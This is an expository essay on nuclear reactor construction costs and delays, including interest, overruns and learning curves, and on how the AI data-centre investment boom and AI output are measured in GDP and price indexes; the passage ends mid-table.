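A plant's overnight cost leaves out interest, as if the builder finished the whole job in one night. In reality the owner has to raise money years before selling any electricity, and interest builds up in the meantime. If the owner spends evenly over T years and interest compounds continuously at a rate r, then

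total cost = overnight cost × (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT)

The table applies this to a plant with an overnight cost of $7 billion.

| Construction time | Total at 3.5% interest | Total at 8% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $7.5 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 6 years | $7.8 billion | $9.0 billion |
| 10 years | $8.4 billion | $10.7 billion |

The energy researcher Shangwei Liu uses the lower rate for China's state-owned nuclear companies in his talk *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*. The higher rate is plausible for a risky private project. A long delay usually raises the overnight cost as well, because the owner has to keep paying for managers, cranes and idle crews.

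Delays before construction cost much less than delays after it. At 8 percent interest, a two-year wait costs about $87 million if a developer has spent $500 million when it applies for a licence, and about $1.4 billion if a finished $8.2 billion plant sits idle. AI that speeds up licensing therefore saves time but relatively little money, unless it also prevents problems during construction.

### What recent plants have cost

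The first four projects in the table use the AP1000 or its Chinese version, and each has two reactors. The fifth is the first of four small reactors at Darlington in Canada. Construction time runs from the first pour of structural concrete, except at Darlington, where it runs from the construction licence.

| Project | Planned cost | Actual cost | Planned time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
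| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | $14 billion | About $35 billion | 4 years | 10 to 11 years |
| V.C. Summer 2 and 3, United States | $9.8 billion | Over $9 billion, unfinished | 4 to 5 years | Abandoned after 4 years |
| Sanmen 1 and 2, China | 32 billion yuan | 50 billion yuan ($7.3 billion) | 4.5 years | About 9 years |
| Lianjiang 1 and 2, China | 38 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) | Under construction | 4.7 years | First unit due in 2028 |
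| Darlington 1, Canada | C$7.7 billion | Higher, estimate due in mid-2027 | 5.5 years | Longer, estimate due in mid-2027 |

A 2006 plan for the AP1000 allowed only 42 months from the first concrete to commercial operation. But Vogtle's builders started before engineers had finished the detailed design, and the owner had to ask the NRC for more than 180 licence changes. Some of the prefabricated modules were poorly made, and after decades without new reactors the United States had too few experienced workers. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. Spangler and colleagues estimate that the bankruptcy and the pandemic together added only about $600 per kilowatt to an overnight cost of $15,000, so they explain little of the overrun.

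The V.C. Summer project in South Carolina had the same design and many of the same problems. Its owners gave up in August 2017 after spending over $9 billion. Finishing the reactors could have brought the total to $24 billion. The NRC had approved NuScale's design, but a group of utilities in Utah and nearby states cancelled the company's first planned plant in 2023, before construction began, after the expected cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion.

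Darlington's reactors, at 300 megawatts each, were supposed to be easier to build. In November 2026 the owner, Ontario Power Generation, announced that the first would miss its October 2030 opening date and go over budget, according to World Nuclear News' *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit* (2026). The company blamed the supplier's unfinished engineering, although the supplier also cited inflation and other factors. Keefer (2026), in *OPG Acknowledges the West's First SMR Is Behind Schedule*, infers that construction has got ahead of the detailed design, causing rework. Vogtle had a very similar problem.

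The budget for all four Darlington reactors is C$20.9 billion. The first unit's cost includes C$1.6 billion for facilities that all four will share (Joule Post, 2026). Without those facilities, the first unit would cost C$6.1 billion and the other three an average of C$4.4 billion. The budget therefore assumes that later units will cost an average of 28 percent less than the first, although the company has not yet finished any of the four.

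### Do later plants cost less?

China is building its second series of AP1000-type reactors much faster than it built its first. Builders placed the top of the containment vessel, the steel shell around the reactor, an average of 797 days after pouring the first concrete, compared with 1,641 days in the first series. A larger reactor based on the same design, at Shidao Bay, took 5.3 years to start supplying electricity.

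The cost savings are less certain. Lianjiang's budget is about a quarter below the final cost of Sanmen's first two reactors, but Lianjiang could go over budget. Sanmen's original budget was even lower than Lianjiang's, and its final cost was 54 percent over that budget.

Costs have often risen as countries built more reactors. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) finds that American overnight costs rose about tenfold between the 1960s and 2000s and that French costs at least doubled. Chinese costs had halved by the early 2000s and have been fairly stable since. The paper attributes the fall mainly to Chinese firms replacing expensive imports. Some Chinese components cost half as much as foreign ones.

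Liu found little sign in China that experience alone made reactors cheaper. Construction firms got faster at building the structures, which are similar from plant to plant, but installation firms got slower as equipment became more complicated. The first reactors of a new design took unusually long, which fits the Chinese AP1000 results. Repetition seems to remove first-time mistakes but not to lower prices steadily, as mass production did for solar panels.

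American builders could still save a lot by avoiding those mistakes. Vogtle's second new reactor cost around 20 percent less than its first. Spangler and colleagues project overnight costs of $10,000, $7,800 and $6,200 per kilowatt for the next three two-reactor AP1000 plants, with construction times falling from seven years to five and a half. They call these projections preliminary, and the gains depend on building without long gaps.

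Earlier cost forecasts were far too optimistic. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study estimated that the next American AP1000 should cost $4,300 per kilowatt in 2018 dollars, according to World Nuclear News' *AP1000 remains attractive option for US market, says MIT*. An update, Shirvan (2024), *2024 Total Cost Projection of Next AP1000*, puts the cost at $9,300 to $11,600 per kilowatt. Inflation explains only part of the increase. The earlier figure was for a competently run project, and the United States has not yet completed one with this design.

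### How much could a better design save?

Spangler and colleagues also estimate how much of Vogtle's overnight cost an experienced builder could avoid. The table applies their percentages to $14,400 per kilowatt, which excludes the effects of the bankruptcy and the pandemic. It then adds 8 percent interest over 9.6 years for the first plant and a little over four years for a mature one.

| Cost per kilowatt | First plant | Mature plant |
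|---|---|---|
| Rework | $5,000 | none |
| Low labour productivity | $2,300 | none |
| Inexperience and lack of standardisation | $1,900 | none |
| Remaining construction cost | $5,200 | $5,200 |
| Interest | $7,300 | $1,000 |
| Total | $21,700 | $6,200 |

Better engineering could help most by reducing rework. If designers finished every drawing before construction began, and this eliminated all rework and shortened the job to six and a half years, the first plant's total cost would fall by about 43 percent. This is an upper limit, because some of Vogtle's rework came from poor manufacturing. The saving is still far larger than the whole cost of the design work, so AI may help a first plant most by finishing and checking the drawings early.

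AI could also reduce the cost of managing construction. World Nuclear News' *MIT study explores reasons behind new-build cost overruns* reports that most of the historical rise in American reactor construction costs came from indirect costs, which include engineering and supervision. Much of this is cognitive work. But supervisors are needed on site partly because many people do difficult physical work there, and that need would remain until the physical work changed too.

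For a mature plant, a new kind of reactor would save less. The reactor and the equipment around it typically account for 10 to 20 percent of a large plant's overnight cost, while site work and installation account for around half. Even if the reactor and that equipment were free, the plant would therefore save at most about $1,000 of the $5,200. A design that needed smaller buildings and less concrete could save more.

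The same reactor design costs very different amounts in different countries, which is the strongest evidence that cost depends on more than the design. The AP1000s at Sanmen in China had an overnight cost of about $2,400 per kilowatt, compared with $11,000 at Vogtle in the United States before adjusting for inflation. Exchange rates and wages make the comparison rough, but they can't account for all of the gap. Liu also finds that a Chinese design costs about twice as much to build in Pakistan as in China.

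### From one plant to hundreds

Doubling the United States' electricity supply using only AP1000 reactors would take about 490 of them. If the country built them over ten years at $6,200 per kilowatt, the overnight cost would be roughly $330 billion a year, or about 1 percent of GDP. That is less than half of what the four largest data-centre companies plan to invest in 2026.

Building fast enough would be harder than raising the money. The country would have to finish 49 reactors a year, whereas China has recently approved about ten a year. Energy Connects' *China Approves 10 New Reactors in Nuclear Power Ramp-Up* (2025) puts the expected cost of one batch of ten at $27 billion.

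Starting many plants at once also risks repeating the same mistake in all of them. American and Chinese companies began work on eight AP1000s before any was finished, and all eight had serious delays. An owner could avoid this by waiting until the first plant worked, but might spend five years waiting and another five building the next ones. Electricity was already the slowest important industry to double in Binder's model, which assumed average construction lags of at most a year. If spending is spread evenly over construction, a reactor that takes five years to build has an average lag of two and a half years.

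### Robot builders and factory-made reactors

Automation could change these proportions considerably. Labour makes up about 58 percent of the cost of a reactor's concrete and 32 percent of the cost of its steel. Strict nuclear quality standards account for 23 percent of the concrete cost and 41 percent of the steel cost. Robots that worked day and night and recorded every weld might reduce both labour and quality costs. If they finished the $7 billion plant in two years instead of ten, interest at 8 percent would fall from $3.7 billion to $0.6 billion. Robots could also share what they learned on one site with every other site at once, so Liu's finding that experience helps little may not apply to them.

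Building reactors in factories is another way to cut site work, and it makes repetition easier. But small reactors start out more expensive per kilowatt. By a common engineering rule, a reactor's total cost rises with the 0.6 power of its size, so a 300-megawatt reactor costs 62 percent more per kilowatt than a 1,000-megawatt one. If the cost of small reactors fell by 15 percent each time the number built doubled, the eighth would be as cheap per kilowatt as the large one. If it fell by only 5 percent, a factory would have to make about 670 to reach the same cost. The initial gap could be smaller than the rule implies, because large reactors have often been more complicated to build, and Liu found that size made little difference to cost in China.

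Nobody has made enough small reactors to measure how fast their cost falls, and Liu calls factory learning an open question. At Vogtle, badly made factory modules created new problems. Robots and factories would probably help later plants more than first ones, because they can't prevent rework while engineers are still changing the design.

### Fusion

Fusion reactors, which would release energy by joining light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones, are at an earlier stage, and none sells electricity yet. In a 2022 experiment at the National Ignition Facility in California, the fuel released more energy than the lasers delivered to it, but the lasers drew roughly 100 times as much energy from the grid as the fuel released.

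Helion began work in July 2025 on a fusion plant in Washington State that is meant to supply Microsoft with power from 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans one in Virginia for the early 2030s. Google DeepMind announced in October 2025 that it was working with Commonwealth on AI to control the plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens.

AI may help developers find a working design sooner, but they would then have to build a first plant with new magnets, new materials and a new supply chain. Cheap fuel would be a small advantage over existing reactors, whose fuel already costs little compared with construction.

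## How does the AI building boom show up in GDP?

Data centres add to GDP while they are being built, just as a nuclear reactor does for years before it supplies any electricity. A building boom therefore raises GDP whether or not the new capital proves useful. Company accounts work differently, as described in an article from Columbia Business School. When Amazon buys chips, it deducts their cost from its profits over several years, whereas the national accounts record the whole purchase as investment at once.

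### A $100 billion data centre

Suppose a company in the United States spends $100 billion in one year on a data centre, including $60 billion on imported chips. Investment rises by $100 billion and imports rise by $60 billion. Statisticians subtract imports because GDP measures only domestic production, so GDP rises by $40 billion, the value of what people in the United States produced, such as the building and the installation work. The subtraction doesn't mean that imports make the country poorer.

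These proportions are realistic. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and buildings and power the other third. The Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, assumes that imports supply about 90 percent of the computers and 10 percent of the construction. Together, these figures imply that imports make up 63 percent of the cost of a campus.

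If the company builds an identical data centre the next year, GDP stays $40 billion higher than before the boom but doesn't rise further. Building data centres adds to GDP growth only while spending on them keeps increasing.

Once the data centre opens, it sells computing, mostly to other firms. Statisticians treat the computing that firms buy as an intermediate good, like the flour in a loaf of bread. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI services and does the same work for the same fees, the AI supplier's contribution to GDP rises by $1 million and the law firm's falls by $1 million. GDP rises only if the law firm gets more done, or if people it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

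Korinek and McKelvey (2026) write in *Measuring the AI Economy* that most AI production cancels out in this way. They propose a separate measure, "AI GDP", that treats the AI sector as an economy trading with the human one. They estimate that American spending on AI computing rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. Separate accounts would make this activity easier to follow, but the AI sector could grow very fast without people outside it gaining much.

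### What counts as investment

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis divide AI's contribution to growth into information processing equipment, software, research and development, and data-centre construction, according to the Richmond Fed. Research is the newest of these categories, because until the 2008 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for GDP, statisticians treated a company's research as a running cost rather than an investment. Korinek and McKelvey argue that developing an AI model is also investment, because the model keeps producing answers after training ends. They suggest that statistical agencies give models their own category.

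Training staff and reorganising work still count mostly as running costs. Suppose a bank buys $10 million of AI software and uses $50 million worth of staff time to redesign how it approves loans. Statisticians record only $10 million of investment, even if the new procedures last for a decade.

The 2025 edition of the rulebook names AI as a distinct type of software and recommends recording data as an asset. Naming AI separately makes AI investment easier to see but adds nothing to GDP, because software already counted as investment. Recording data as an asset does add to measured investment, by an amount based mainly on what the data costs to produce.

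The new rules leave large gaps, according to Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*:

- **Free use.** In May 2025 about 15.5 million people paid for OpenAI's standard plan, out of some 400 million weekly users. The accounts show almost nothing for the value that the others received.
- **Business use.** Surveys ask firms whether they use AI but seldom how much they spend on it, and they usually combine AI purchases with other software.
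- **Things AI makes.** Statisticians value a film or a design at its market price or its production cost. AI can make one for almost nothing, and often no comparable sale exists to supply a price.
- **Data.** The value of a data set depends partly on how good the models trained on it become, which its cost doesn't reflect.

Coyle and Poquiz also expect the national accounts to miss changes in how firms work. If anyone had compiled tables of industry purchases during the Industrial Revolution, they would have shown cotton mills buying more steam engines and producing more cotton, but not that spinners had moved from cottages to factories. Statisticians would have had to count factories and urban textile workers to see that move. Coyle and Poquiz want similar counts of the tasks people do today.

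### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity dips before it rises because statisticians miss spending on reorganisation. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

In a simple example, an economy produces 100 a year with fixed numbers of workers and machines. For five years, firms use 2 percent of those workers and machines to redesign their work instead of making goods. The new procedures don't wear out, and each year they yield 15 percent of what firms have spent on them so far.

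| Year | Redesign work, which statisticians miss | Return on earlier redesign | Measured output | True output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 98.6 | 100.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.2 | 99.2 | 101.2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.5 | 101.5 | 101.5 |

In the first year, measured productivity falls by 2 percent, although people produce as much as before. In the sixth year, workers go back to making things that statisticians count, so measured output grows by 2.3 percent while true output grows by only 0.3 percent. Measured productivity ends up 1.5 percent higher than it started, and all of that gain is the return on an asset worth 10 that never appeared in the accounts.

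The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI because of weak productivity figures, but a technology that achieved nothing would produce the same dip. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that economists disagreed about whether the upturn had begun, and quoted Torsten Slok's remark that AI is everywhere "except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Distinguishing a J-curve from a technology that achieves nothing requires direct evidence of how much firms spend on reorganisation, and whether the firms that spend more later outperform the others.

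### Evidence from the Federal Reserve

Four economists on the Federal Reserve Board's staff reviewed the American data in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, November 2026). They find a clear effect on investment and on some prices. The effects on productivity and employment appear small so far. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but like Syverson, they think the causes mostly predate generative AI.

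A Chinese news report on the paper, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), gives more of the paper's figures. Companies planned over $1 trillion of new data centres in 2025, compared with almost $300 billion in 2024. About half of the spending goes on imports. More than 40 percent of workers use AI at work, but only about 10 percent use it daily. About 20 percent of firms use AI according to the Census Bureau's survey, compared with 58 to 78 percent in other surveys. The results depend on the question and on how much weight large firms receive. Firms use AI relatively little in research and development, where it could raise growth for longest.

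Prices for computers and related goods have risen, whereas a productivity gain would normally lower them. A group of consumer goods that includes computers, software and video equipment became almost 8 percent more expensive in the year to March 2026, after getting about 3 percent cheaper in each of the previous three years. Data centres compete for the same memory chips, and some software companies may be charging for new AI features. Prices for computers and related equipment then rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter (Baker (2026), *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*). Part of the increase in spending therefore reflects higher prices, not more equipment. If spending on computers rises by 30 percent and their prices by 13 percent, real investment rises by only 15 percent.

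### How much of recent growth came from AI?

Published estimates of AI's contribution range from almost all of American growth to almost none.

Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of GDP but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The 92 percent figure does not subtract imports. Furman also warned that the economy would probably have grown without the boom, because lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries.

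*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three other Federal Reserve economists, adds up the contributions to growth from software, computers, data centres and power facilities, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the result for the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent. AI-related investment contributed 0.73 percentage points of that growth, after a deduction of 0.45 points for imports.

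The economist Menzie Chinn finds that imports cancelled out nearly all of AI investment's contribution to GDP growth in the third quarter. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), he compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers and semiconductors, and the two are about equal. The government first estimated that investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent that quarter (Wiseman (2026), *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

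In November 2026, Furman estimated the effect of the boom as a whole by putting the additional spending on data centres since mid-2024 into the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy, which also allows for higher interest rates. By his estimate, GDP in the third quarter of 2026 was about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without the building. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend more, doubles the estimate to 0.6 percent.

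| Source | Period | What it includes | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Fortune | First half of 2025 | All information processing equipment and software | 92% of growth | No estimate |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Software, computers, data centres, power facilities | About 1.2 points of 2.1% growth | 0.73 points |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Computers and software | Large | About zero |
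| Furman | Mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2026 | Data centres and their equipment, above the earlier trend | 1.3% of GDP | 0.3% of GDP |

Much of the range in estimates comes from how they treat imports. Soto and colleagues subtract only part of the trade in computers, because households buy some of them, while Chinn subtracts all of it and the trade in semiconductors too. The estimates also define AI differently. No line in the national accounts records AI investment, so some economists count every office laptop and accounting program as AI investment. Others, including Furman and Epoch AI, extend the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending forward and attribute any spending above it to AI. This method becomes less accurate each year, as other changes also move spending away from the old trend.

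A contribution's share of growth also depends on the growth figure used. A contribution of 0.73 points is 35 percent of growth when the economy grows by 2.1 percent. It would be 21 percent of the 3.4 percent growth that the government first estimated for the third quarter, and 17 percent of the revised figure of 4.3 percent.

Only Furman tries to estimate what would have happened without the boom. AI projects compete with others for builders and money, and over the past year spending on commercial and industrial construction other than data centres and power fell by 13 percent after adjusting for costs. Simple accounting counts a new data centre as AI's contribution to GDP but doesn't subtract any other construction it displaced. Furman's estimate is therefore the most useful of the four, though it relies on a single model and leaves out anything the data centres produce.

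### The missing value of chip design

All the estimates that subtract imports could be too low, because American statisticians miss most of what the chip designer Nvidia contributes. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives an example in which Nvidia pays a Taiwanese factory $10,000 to make a chip and sells it for $40,000 to a foreign company that builds servers. An American data centre then pays $50,000 for the chip as part of a server. The accounts subtract $50,000 as an import. But $30,000 of that is the value of design work done in the United States, which statisticians don't record as an export because the chip was abroad when Nvidia sold it.

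If the $60 billion of chips in the earlier example had the same proportions, $36 billion of their price would be American design.

| Billions of dollars | Current method | With chip design as an export |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | +100 | +100 |
| Exports | 0 | +36 |
| Imports | −60 | −60 |
| GDP | +40 | +76 |

Epoch AI estimates that this omission lowered measured American growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis confirmed that it does not count such sales as exports. They would count under international guidelines, but the agency has not adopted that rule, partly because the data are hard to collect and partly because critics objected to counting foreign production as American manufacturing. Taiwan does follow the guidelines, so the missing value does not appear in its GDP either.

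The size of the gap is less certain than its existence, because Epoch AI uses Nvidia's American operating profit as a stand-in for the missing value. Correcting for a gap of that size would roughly double Furman's estimate of the building boom's effect, although some of the chips went to data centres in other countries. Nvidia's profits appear in gross domestic income, which adds up earnings instead of spending, but that measure has its own errors, such as missing income that people hide from the tax authorities.

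### Subtracting wear

Net domestic product is GDP minus depreciation. For most of the past century the two grew at similar rates, so economists could use GDP and ignore the difference. Chips lose value quickly, which makes the difference matter more.

Suppose the $100 billion data centre, once open, adds $22 billion a year to GDP after paying for electricity and other running costs. In the first year, its chips lose 25 percent of their value and the rest of the data centre loses 5 percent. An office building of the same price loses 2 percent and adds $7 billion a year.

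| Billions of dollars, first year of use | Data centre | Office building |
|---|---|---|
| Added to GDP | 22 | 7 |
| Depreciation | 17 | 2 |
| Added to net domestic product | 5 | 5 |

The data centre is three times as valuable as the other building when judged by GDP. But $17 billion of its yearly output only offsets wear, so the country gains equally from the two buildings. If the data centre found no customers, GDP after its opening would be the same as if it had never existed, but net domestic product would be $17 billion lower.

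Depreciation is already large compared with the measured gains. Wachter and Wachter's figures imply that annual depreciation at the five biggest American spenders will rise from $155 billion in 2022 to about $360 billion at the end of 2026. The increase is around 0.6 percent of GDP, twice what Furman estimates the boom has added. The data centres would therefore have to add about $100 billion a year to output, beyond their running costs, before the boom raised net domestic product. That threshold would be lower if chips lasted longer than Wachter and Wachter assume.

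Net domestic product still includes new construction as soon as builders finish it, so it can't show in advance which data centres will prove useful. Statisticians also estimate depreciation from standard asset lives, so if a better chip suddenly made existing ones obsolete, the official figures would be slow to show the loss.

### Signs of a productivity gain

In a spending boom, investment and imports rise together and builders work longer hours. With a productivity gain, the industries that use AI would produce more from the same hours and equipment. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity grows faster in industries where AI can do much of the work, such as finance and professional services, than in industries like construction and hospitality. It was already growing faster in the first group, but the trends had not changed much by mid-2026.

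Firms can also raise output for a while by working people and machines harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of total factor productivity that removes this effect. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (Luck) reports that this measure grew by 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that industries with more AI use had faster productivity growth, but that AI use explained little of the national pickup since late 2022, most of which came from a few industries.

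In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American firms, executives reported larger gains from AI than the researchers could measure. The executives may be noticing improvements before they appear in the data, as the J-curve predicts, or overestimating the benefits of a tool they have just paid for.

A clearer test will come when data-centre spending stops rising. Its direct contribution to growth will then fall to about zero, even if companies keep spending as much as before. If output per hour continues to grow unusually fast in the industries that use AI, data-centre spending can't be the reason. The test will be harder to interpret if spending collapses instead. Furman estimates that an end to the boom, along with the loss of its stock-market gains, would take about half a percentage point off growth in the following year, enough to hide a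 modest productivity gain in the GDP figures.

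## Would real GDP count cheaper, better and entirely new goods?

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending on each kind of product by a price index for that product. If AI halved the price of washing machines and spending on them fell by 40 percent, real output of washing machines would rise by 20 percent.

The method works well for products that stay the same. But AI is likely to change what people buy as well as what it costs, and measured growth then depends on how statisticians treat better products, new products and shifts in spending.

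### Better products

The simplest approach, the matched-model method, compares prices only for products on sale in both months. Suppose a company charges $10 for a million tokens, the word fragments by which AI firms bill customers. It then launches a model twice as capable at the same price and keeps selling the old one for $10. A matched-model index shows no change, although a dollar now buys twice the capability.

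A hedonic index adjusts prices for changes in quality by estimating what buyers pay for each feature. In an example from City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026), vacuum cleaners with 10 percent more suction cost $10 more on average, so a $10 price rise that comes with 10 percent more suction doesn't count as inflation. With such adjustments, the American consumer price index for computers fell by about three quarters from 2005 to 2018, according to the blog Conversable Economist. Few people's spending on computers fell that much, because almost everyone in 2018 wanted a better computer than those sold in 2005.

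The choice of method makes a large difference for AI. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies both the matched-model and hedonic methods to posted AI prices from January 2025 to July 2026. The matched-model index falls by 7 percent a year and the hedonic index by about 40 percent. Average posted prices rose slightly, so the whole hedonic decline comes from more capable models. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models without a hedonic correction for software in its consumer price index, so it would miss most of such a fall.

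The estimate of a 40 percent annual decline has a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent, and it relies on benchmark scores to measure quality. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor Zhu's capability scale show signs that newer models were trained on their questions. Without those six, the estimated decline is about 29 percent a year, and the data no longer rule out a decline of zero.

### A boom that fades in the statistics

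To calculate real GDP growth, statisticians average the growth rates of each product's output, weighting each product by its share of spending. A chained index updates those shares every period. A hypothetical economy shows why these weights matter. It spends 20 percent of its income on manufactured goods and 80 percent on services. Automated factories then double the output of goods every year, while the output of services stays flat.

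With an elasticity of substitution of one half, people buy twice as many goods only if the price of goods falls by three quarters relative to services. Each doubling therefore halves spending on goods relative to services. The table gives growth in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes and can be added across years. A doubling is 69.3 log points.

| Year | Goods' share of spending | Growth with chained weights | Growth at year 0 prices | Growth at year 3 prices |
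|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | | | |
| 1 | 11% | 10.8 | 18.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 6% | 5.9 | 28.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3% | 3.1 | 40.5 | 1.5 |

In the first year, goods average 15.6 percent of spending, and 15.6 percent of 69.3 is 10.8. (American statisticians use a slightly different average, the Fisher index, which would give 12.0, 6.8 and 3.6 if they compared prices once a year.)

The last two columns value every year's output at the prices of a single year. The same economy appears to grow explosively at year 0 prices and to be almost stagnant at year 3 prices. The Bureau of Economic Analysis adopted chained weights in the 1990s, when computer prices were falling rapidly. It gave this sensitivity to the choice of year as its reason, in an article that a reader quotes in a comment on the blog post *What do GDP growth curves really mean*.

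In the chained figures, growth fades even though physical output keeps growing steadily. After three years the factories make eight times as many goods, but real GDP is only about 22 percent higher, and it will never be much more than 25 percent higher. The small rise is correct, because if services are scarce and goods substitute poorly for them, eight times as many goods are worth about as much to people as a fifth more of everything. The same arithmetic produces Baumol's cost disease. It also makes GDP a poor guide to how fast factories are multiplying, and Binder's physical output is more useful for that.

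The result reverses if the elasticity is above one. With an elasticity of two, the price of goods only has to fall by 29 percent for people to buy twice as many, so spending on goods rises. Their share of spending rises from 20 percent to 26, 33 and then 41 percent. Growth rises from 16 log points in the first year to 21 and then 26, and eventually approaches a doubling every year. With an elasticity of exactly one, growth stays at 13.9 log points a year.

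A product can move from one case to the other. In an interview with Epoch AI, Philip Trammell describes a pattern in which spending on a new good rises as the good gets cheaper, then falls once people have nearly all they want. AI services still seem to be in the rising phase, since spending on them has grown quickly while the price of a given capability has fallen.

### New goods, free services and unpaid work

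**New goods.** The price of a new product often falls fastest in its first years. If statisticians add the product to the price index late, they miss that fall and the benefit of being able to buy the product at all, so they understate growth. Korinek and McKelvey recount Jerry Hausman's finding that omitting mobile phones made the American price index for telecommunications rise about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast. If telecommunications made up 2 percent of consumer spending, that error would lower measured consumption growth by only about 0.05 percentage points a year.

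A much larger estimate comes from 5.1 million listings in the catalogues of the American retailer Sears. Verónica Bäcker-Peral and Benjamin Wittenbrink used language models to extract the details of each product and estimated a hedonic index from them. They find that American consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, compared with 10.3-fold in standard figures, according to Marginal Revolution's *Cataloging Growth* (2026). That is 4.2 percent a year instead of 2.6. The estimate covers better goods as well as new ones. For example, $5.98 bought a gingham dress in 1922 and an ornate, all-silk one by 1928. Goods are about a third of consumer spending, so if an error of this size still applied to them, standard figures would understate annual consumption growth by roughly half a percentage point.

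**Free services** also hide growth when they improve or spread, because the accounts include no household spending on them. Economists can value a free service by offering people money to give it up. In *GDPb*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues use such experiments to estimate that counting Facebook's benefits would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points to annual growth. A broader British estimate values the digital leisure that households produce with free services at 8 percent of GDP, though Riley (2025), in *It's Time to Modernize Measures of Growth*, calls this estimate preliminary. If that value built up over 20 years, the accounts missed about 0.4 percentage points of growth a year. Free AI could have a similar effect, but most of its users started recently, and these studies don't cover it.

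**Work at home.** A family that uses AI to plan meals or fill in a tax return is doing work that GDP has never included. If the family used to pay an adviser $300 for the tax return, GDP falls by $300 at first, although the return still gets done. GDP recovers when the family spends the money on something else and the adviser finds other work. Brookings' *Counting AI*, by Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson, notes that even special accounts for housework would measure this work poorly, because they value it by the hours people put in. If a robot took over the cleaning, those accounts could record a fall in output.

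No good estimate exists yet of how much growth GDP leaves out when people use AI at home. As a rough guide, if AI saved each of 270 million American adults an hour a week, and an hour were worth $20, the gain would be $280 billion a year, or 0.9 percent of GDP. If that gain took five years to arrive, GDP would understate growth by slightly less than 0.2 percentage points a year over that period.

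### Medicines and longer lives

GDP includes what patients and insurers pay for a medicine, which can be far less than the value of the life it saves. Suppose a new pill gives a million people an extra year of healthy life and costs $5,000 per person. Spending on the pill is $5 billion, but if people value a healthy year at $100,000, the benefit is $100 billion, or about 0.3 percent of American GDP.

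Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to measure such benefits for the whole economy. Their slides begin with the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836. Antibiotics did not exist yet, so he could not have bought one at any price. They therefore start from how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. A person who will give up more consumption for the same small reduction in risk must, other things equal, expect more from the rest of life.

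By this method, an American's expected lifetime wellbeing may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas conventional calculations based on consumption give about a doubling. But the estimate is extremely sensitive to the interest rate. If the correct rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, the same method gives a fall in wellbeing of more than half. Longer lives almost certainly make GDP understate progress, but nobody yet knows by how much.

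### AI output that grows more than twentyfold a year

The most dramatic gap is in AI itself. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted American AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in both 2024 and 2025. Their calculation has four main steps:

1. They use data centres' electricity consumption and the types of chip installed to estimate hours of chip use, then multiply by rental prices. By this measure, spending rose by 142 percent in 2025.
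2. They assume that half the computing answers users' requests and half develops new models. AI companies publish little about the split, so the assumption rests on anecdotal evidence.
3. For users' requests, they follow the price of the cheapest model at each level of capability. It fell by about 97 percent a year per token. Answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, so the effective price fell by 94 percent, and a dollar bought about 16 times as much.
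4. For development, they use research on algorithms, which finds that training a model of a given quality takes about a third as much computing each year.

Together, these steps imply that output in 2025 was almost 24 times its 2024 level. For their AI GDP measure, Korinek and McKelvey add AI companies' profit margins and subtract electricity and labour. By this measure, AI GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, and its real growth was nearly 2,700 percent.

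Most of that growth comes from the price index. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) divides the launch prices of leading models by their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index and finds that this adjusted price fell 38.5 percent a year. The table combines each price estimate with the same 142 percent rise in spending.

| Price measure | Annual fall in price | Implied growth in real output |
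|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | 7% | 160% |
| Bontadini and colleagues | 38.5% | 290% |
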